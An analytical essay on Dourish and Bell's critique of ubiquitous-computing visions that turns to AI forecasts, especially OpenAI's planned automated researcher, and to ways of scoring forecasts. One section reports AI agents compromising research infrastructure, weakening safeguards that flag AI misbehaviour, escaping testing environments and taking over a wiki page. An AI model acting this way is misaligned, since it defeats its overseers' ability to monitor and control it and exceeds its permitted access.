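Dourish and Bell use ethnography to study such differences, but they object to how their field uses it. Reviewers expect an ethnographic paper to end with "implications for design", often as a list of requirements. Dourish and Bell joke that an ethnographer who comes back having learned only that a device should be green, fit in a handbag and run for three weeks on two batteries has not done much ethnography. Such lists go out of date quickly and make the ethnographer serve the designer. They also present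 any gap between how designers imagined a product and how people use it as a fault to correct, whereas for an ethnographer that gap is "where all the interesting stuff happens". Sometimes a study's most useful result is a recommendation not to build something.

Dourish and Bell advise designers to "read for theory", and their best example is Catherine Lutz's study of emotion on the Micronesian island of Ifaluk, where *song* means justified anger. Adults may warn children that their noise will provoke *song*, and failing to share food properly may provoke it too. To recognise the feeling as *song*, people need to know what their community considers wrong. Many computer scientists who want machines to detect emotions treat an emotion as a private state inside one person. If Lutz is right, a machine that measures only the body may miss part of what makes the feeling anger. Her work gives designers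 a reason to question what a product is supposed to measure, even though it doesn't supply a feature for the next one.

### The view from the shed

Bell and Dourish (2006) apply this approach to the home in *Back to the shed*. They begin with Jim, who farms cattle and sheep in rural Australia and keeps his office in an old shearers' shed about 100 metres from the house. It contains a computer, two printers and a broken fax machine that he uses as a photocopier. His wife, Sara, comes in every two weeks with the housekeeper to clean, and Jim worries that they will throw out something important.

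Bell and Dourish approach the "smart home" from the shed rather than the kitchen or living room, where designers usually start. They reason that people at the margins of an institution often notice what those at the centre take for granted. In Britain and Australia the shed is traditionally a man's space, thought of as dirty and dangerous in contrast to a clean, safe house. Much of this contrast is convention. In Britain in 2002, accidents in sheds, garages, greenhouses and similar outbuildings led to about 36,000 hospital visits, compared with about 262,000 for kitchens. People spend far more time in kitchens, so the totals do not show which is riskier per hour, but they hardly support the idea that the house is safe.

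The shed is also where people take things apart, repair them and get them ready for use indoors. Designers who expect a family to program its devices in the living room are moving shed work into the house. They are also making assumptions about who will do it, since a study that Bell and Dourish cite found that men and women programmed different household devices for different reasons. A list of requirements would probably not have produced this insight. The evidence is slight, however: one household described in detail, some cartoons, popular books about sheds and a handful of statistics. The essay is a good source of questions for a larger study, but it gives little indication of how common these arrangements are.

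Writing about mobility, Dourish and Bell observe that newcomers who cross London by Underground experience the city as a set of islands until they walk between two stations and find them a few streets apart. In the chapter on privacy, they compare very different ethnographic studies to question what designers usually mean by the word.

### Does the remedy work?

John Vines (2011), a design researcher who reviewed the book for *Leonardo*, found a contradiction in how it treats design. For most of the book, Dourish and Bell present technology as a product of society that people absorb into their existing lives. In the last chapter, they want designers to build theoretical arguments into new devices, which would reveal unfamiliar aspects of the world and change how people can act in it. Vines complained that they offer little help in telling when design is passive, as in the first account, and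 when it is active, as in the second.

Both accounts can be true. Singapore's road pricing grew out of a particular government's way of managing a small, crowded island, and it then changed how often people drove into the centre but did not move them onto public transport. But Vines is right that Dourish and Bell need to explain why a design changes one habit and not another. Their second chapter contains a suitable case, which they did not use for this purpose.

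Vines also feared that the book would have little effect on the people who build technology. Readers who already accepted ethnography would agree with it, and others might struggle with its language. Weiser had reached a wide audience by crossing disciplinary boundaries, if rather crudely, and Vines thought that Bell and Dourish might need to be less strict about their own discipline's boundaries. Abowd's essay partly supports this worry. As a leading engineer in the field, he was the kind of reader they needed, and he knew their argument well enough to answer it. He agreed that ubiquitous computing had arrived, but he concluded that researchers should look for the next vision.

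## Reading forecasts and hype about AI

*Divining a Digital Future* mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, as one of several earlier fields with founding ideas comparable to those of ubiquitous computing. Dourish and Bell published it fourteen years before OpenAI set a date for a machine that could do AI research, so readers can apply its argument to such forecasts only by analogy.

### What Bell and others have said about AI

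Bell took up the subject while she was still at Intel. In an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, she grouped AI with earlier technologies because she found people's responses to it "remarkably familiar". She compared those responses with the consulting firm Gartner's hype curve, on which attention to a new technology rises steeply and then drops. In another interview, summarised in Experientia's *Genevieve Bell*, she argued that fear of AI has more to do with people's fear of each other than with killer robots. In *Talking to Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2017) treated fiction and engineering as one history, reasoning that people have built the AI they imagined.

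These remarks continue the book's interest in stories and how people react to them. They are little help in estimating what AI will be able to do, or when, because people can react to something new the same way they reacted to earlier technologies. Dourish has stayed closer to the original subject, and in a chapter on the challenges facing ubiquitous computing again preferred studying places already full of technology to envisioning new ones.

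*Technofutures in Stasis* (Hong, 2021) extended the book's argument to "smart" devices. Hong, a communication scholar who worked through Weiser's papers at Stanford, compared the public to people in a waiting room who arrange their lives around what lies behind the door. They neglect problems on their own side because the promised technology is supposed to solve them. Hong also argued that recycled visions of the future preserve old social arrangements. The robot vacuum cleaner, for example, reflects assumptions about who does the housework. This criticism applies even if the machine works perfectly, so it transfers to AI more easily than the complaint that the promised future keeps being postponed.

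Recent critics of AI have made related arguments. Winograd (2025), in *What's up with AI*, complained that speculation about AI as saviour or apocalypse diverts attention from present problems such as surveillance, income disparity and the erosion of trust. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies that exist or soon will, although people use the idea to allocate resources. That is close to what Dourish and Bell mean by a myth. But a forecast about one test or one company's software can be precise even if "AI" is a vague term.

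### Four questions

Dourish and Bell offer no checklist for forecasts, but their argument suggests four questions:

1. Whose life does the forecast take as normal? Sal, the office worker in Weiser's article, had much the same working day as his colleagues.
2. Does it name a date and a test? A future that is coming "soon" can never be late.
3. What present problem does it defer? Researchers who treated ubiquitous computing as unfinished could leave regulation and public resistance to others.
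4. What is already in use, and where? The answer may be more interesting than the forecast.

A forecast's date is useful only if it doesn't keep changing. Hong found that Weiser ended a 1990 grant proposal to DARPA, the US defence research agency, with the words "December, 1993. This work ends, the future begins." His next proposal, in 1994, ended the same way, with the date 31 December 1997. These were project schedules rather than forecasts, but they suggest that Weiser had some part in the habit of postponing the future. His published articles alone would not show this.

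### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave that date in October 2025 and predicted systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026, The Information reported. OpenAI announced on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal. It published newer figures on 18 November in another *Research acceleration* post (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier".

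OpenAI takes the life of its own research staff as normal here. It measures progress by watching employees work with its latest systems, much as Xerox PARC did with tabs and boards. Its staff are a sensible group to study for a forecast about AI research, but too narrow a group to support OpenAI's further hope that automated research will make advanced intelligence cheap enough to benefit people worldwide. We can learn little from watching researchers about what a nurse or a farmer would do with it.

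The forecast has a date, but it is less clear what would count as meeting it. OpenAI describes a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) under human supervision. Fortune (2026) described a system that could set its own research questions. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote of a "legitimate AI researcher" that could handle entire projects autonomously. A system that did excellent work on questions chosen by its supervisors would meet OpenAI's description but not Fortune's.

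The intern goal shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled person several days. Its agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on a computer, reached that standard with a good deal of direction. In the six months before the September post, more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

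By October, agents completed 35% of such tasks unaided, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the figure was 46%, up from 23%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure capability alone. These results are consistent with the intern goal, which allows for human direction. The 2028 goal would be much easier to judge if OpenAI stated now what success rate it expects, on tasks of what length, and with how much help.

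### Problems left for the future researcher

OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. One of its reasons for building the automated researcher is that such a system could help solve alignment. Dourish and Bell's complaint about deferral fits this reasoning well, because OpenAI is assigning a present problem to a technology that does not exist yet.

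The problem already exists. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October, it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. California has sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, agents escaped from testing environments. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that the intern announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another case of misalignment. Fortune adds that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which a group of its agents took over a German wiki page.

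But OpenAI has also acted on these problems, which someone who examined only its language about the future would miss. After the July discovery, it temporarily shut down part of its training system. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in working weeks, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked.

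OpenAI's restriction of a model called Astra shows why a partial restriction may not slow research much. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction affected which models researchers used far more than how much computing they did.

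### Uneven agents

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats this as a measure of how much work people hand over, rather than how many researchers the agents could replace. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

Their success also varied widely by task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves finished models. A single figure such as 46% doesn't show this range. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call models with such uneven performance "jagged" because they can match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people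 find simple.

Dourish and Bell were more concerned with unevenness between people and places, and OpenAI's figures show some unevenness too. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, compared with $23,000 at the 90th percentile, an almost tenfold difference within one organisation. Few university departments could afford even the smaller amount. A forecast that AI will do research by a certain date does not specify which research it will do or for whom.

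An ethnographer would probably be most interested in a modest finding about office hours. Several OpenAI teams used to hold them to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell. OpenAI describes this as relief from a bottleneck, which it probably is. It would also help to know what else people learned from each other in those sessions, and where new staff learn it now.

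Press coverage can distort such figures within days. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack rigorous support. Taken literally, this includes claims that understate what AI can do as well as claims that overstate it. The summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), an article on the news site TechRadar, says that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without help in 25%, so they may have completed some of the others with human help. Another summary of the article describes researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day", but one researcher in ten used more than that, and the figure is what their usage would cost at list prices.

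### Capabilities that came early

Some promises about AI have resembled the "infinitely postponed" future that Dourish and Bell describe. Thais recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2017 that it was achievable "right now". Musk later had to qualify or withdraw such claims repeatedly.

By contrast, nearly everyone underestimated recent progress in AI capabilities, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the general public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

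Todd's own forecasts were among the more ambitious, and several were still too low. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with known answers, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

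Forecasters were most wrong about unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted this. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had estimated a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

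Thais's paper has aged similarly. It described language models as "perhaps of limited practical utility", but by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion. A warning about hype usually contains a claim about what the technology can do, and readers should check that claim as carefully as the hype.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there have been none. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most had expected but still a small share. So AI passed difficult tests years early while most work continued much as before. Dourish and Bell's approach is most useful for studying that gap, because test scores are little help in predicting how a school or a clinic will use a model.

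### Interpreting a forecast and scoring it

Dourish and Bell use "myth" for a story that motivates people, whether or not it is true. Calling a forecast a myth in this sense is therefore not evidence for or against it. A researcher could learn exactly how the March 2028 date helps OpenAI attract staff and money without learning whether the company will meet it.

Such a study might still find relevant evidence. OpenAI makes its goal more likely by devoting staff and computers to it, as chip engineers did with Moore's law. But the evidence is the effort and its results, which would be just as relevant if nobody had called the goal a myth.

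Phrases such as "we are entering a period when" need interpretation because they leave nothing to check. A forecast with a date and a clear test can be right or wrong, so readers also need to score it, which involves choices too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario AI 2027, which they had deliberately filled with predictions that could turn out false. The scenario combines a story with forecasts, which Reeves thought readers of Weiser had failed to separate, but its figures and dates make it possible to separate them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions.

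| Scorecard | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Compares predicted and actual levels | Most forecasts too low |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | Compares the speed of progress with the scenario's | About 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75% |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Records a hit or a miss at the stated date | One hit and four misses among five settled predictions |

These results are easier to reconcile than they look. The ledger is made up of loud predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and five is a very small sample. It also counts a prediction that comes true late the same as one that never does. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. Many such predictions would count as misses on a ledger of hits and misses.

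Measuring the pace of progress shows how far off a forecast was. If OpenAI's automated researcher arrived in September 2028, six months late, the ledger would record only a miss. But OpenAI announced the goal 29 months before its deadline, and the work would have taken 35 months, so progress would have run at about 83% of the predicted pace. A government preparing for such a system would learn far more from that percentage than from the recorded miss.

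The measured pace also depends on what the scorer averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo's main estimates ranged from 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. Some things moved faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point.

AI is also making forecasts easier to produce. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at conventional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they do on other kinds, including conditional questions about what would follow if a particular party won. Many of Dourish and Bell's questions are harder still to put in a form that anyone can score. People could agree in advance on what would count as an automated researcher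 in March 2028, but would find it much harder to agree on whether it had made research better. A laboratory's owners, its junior staff and people outside it might all give different answers.
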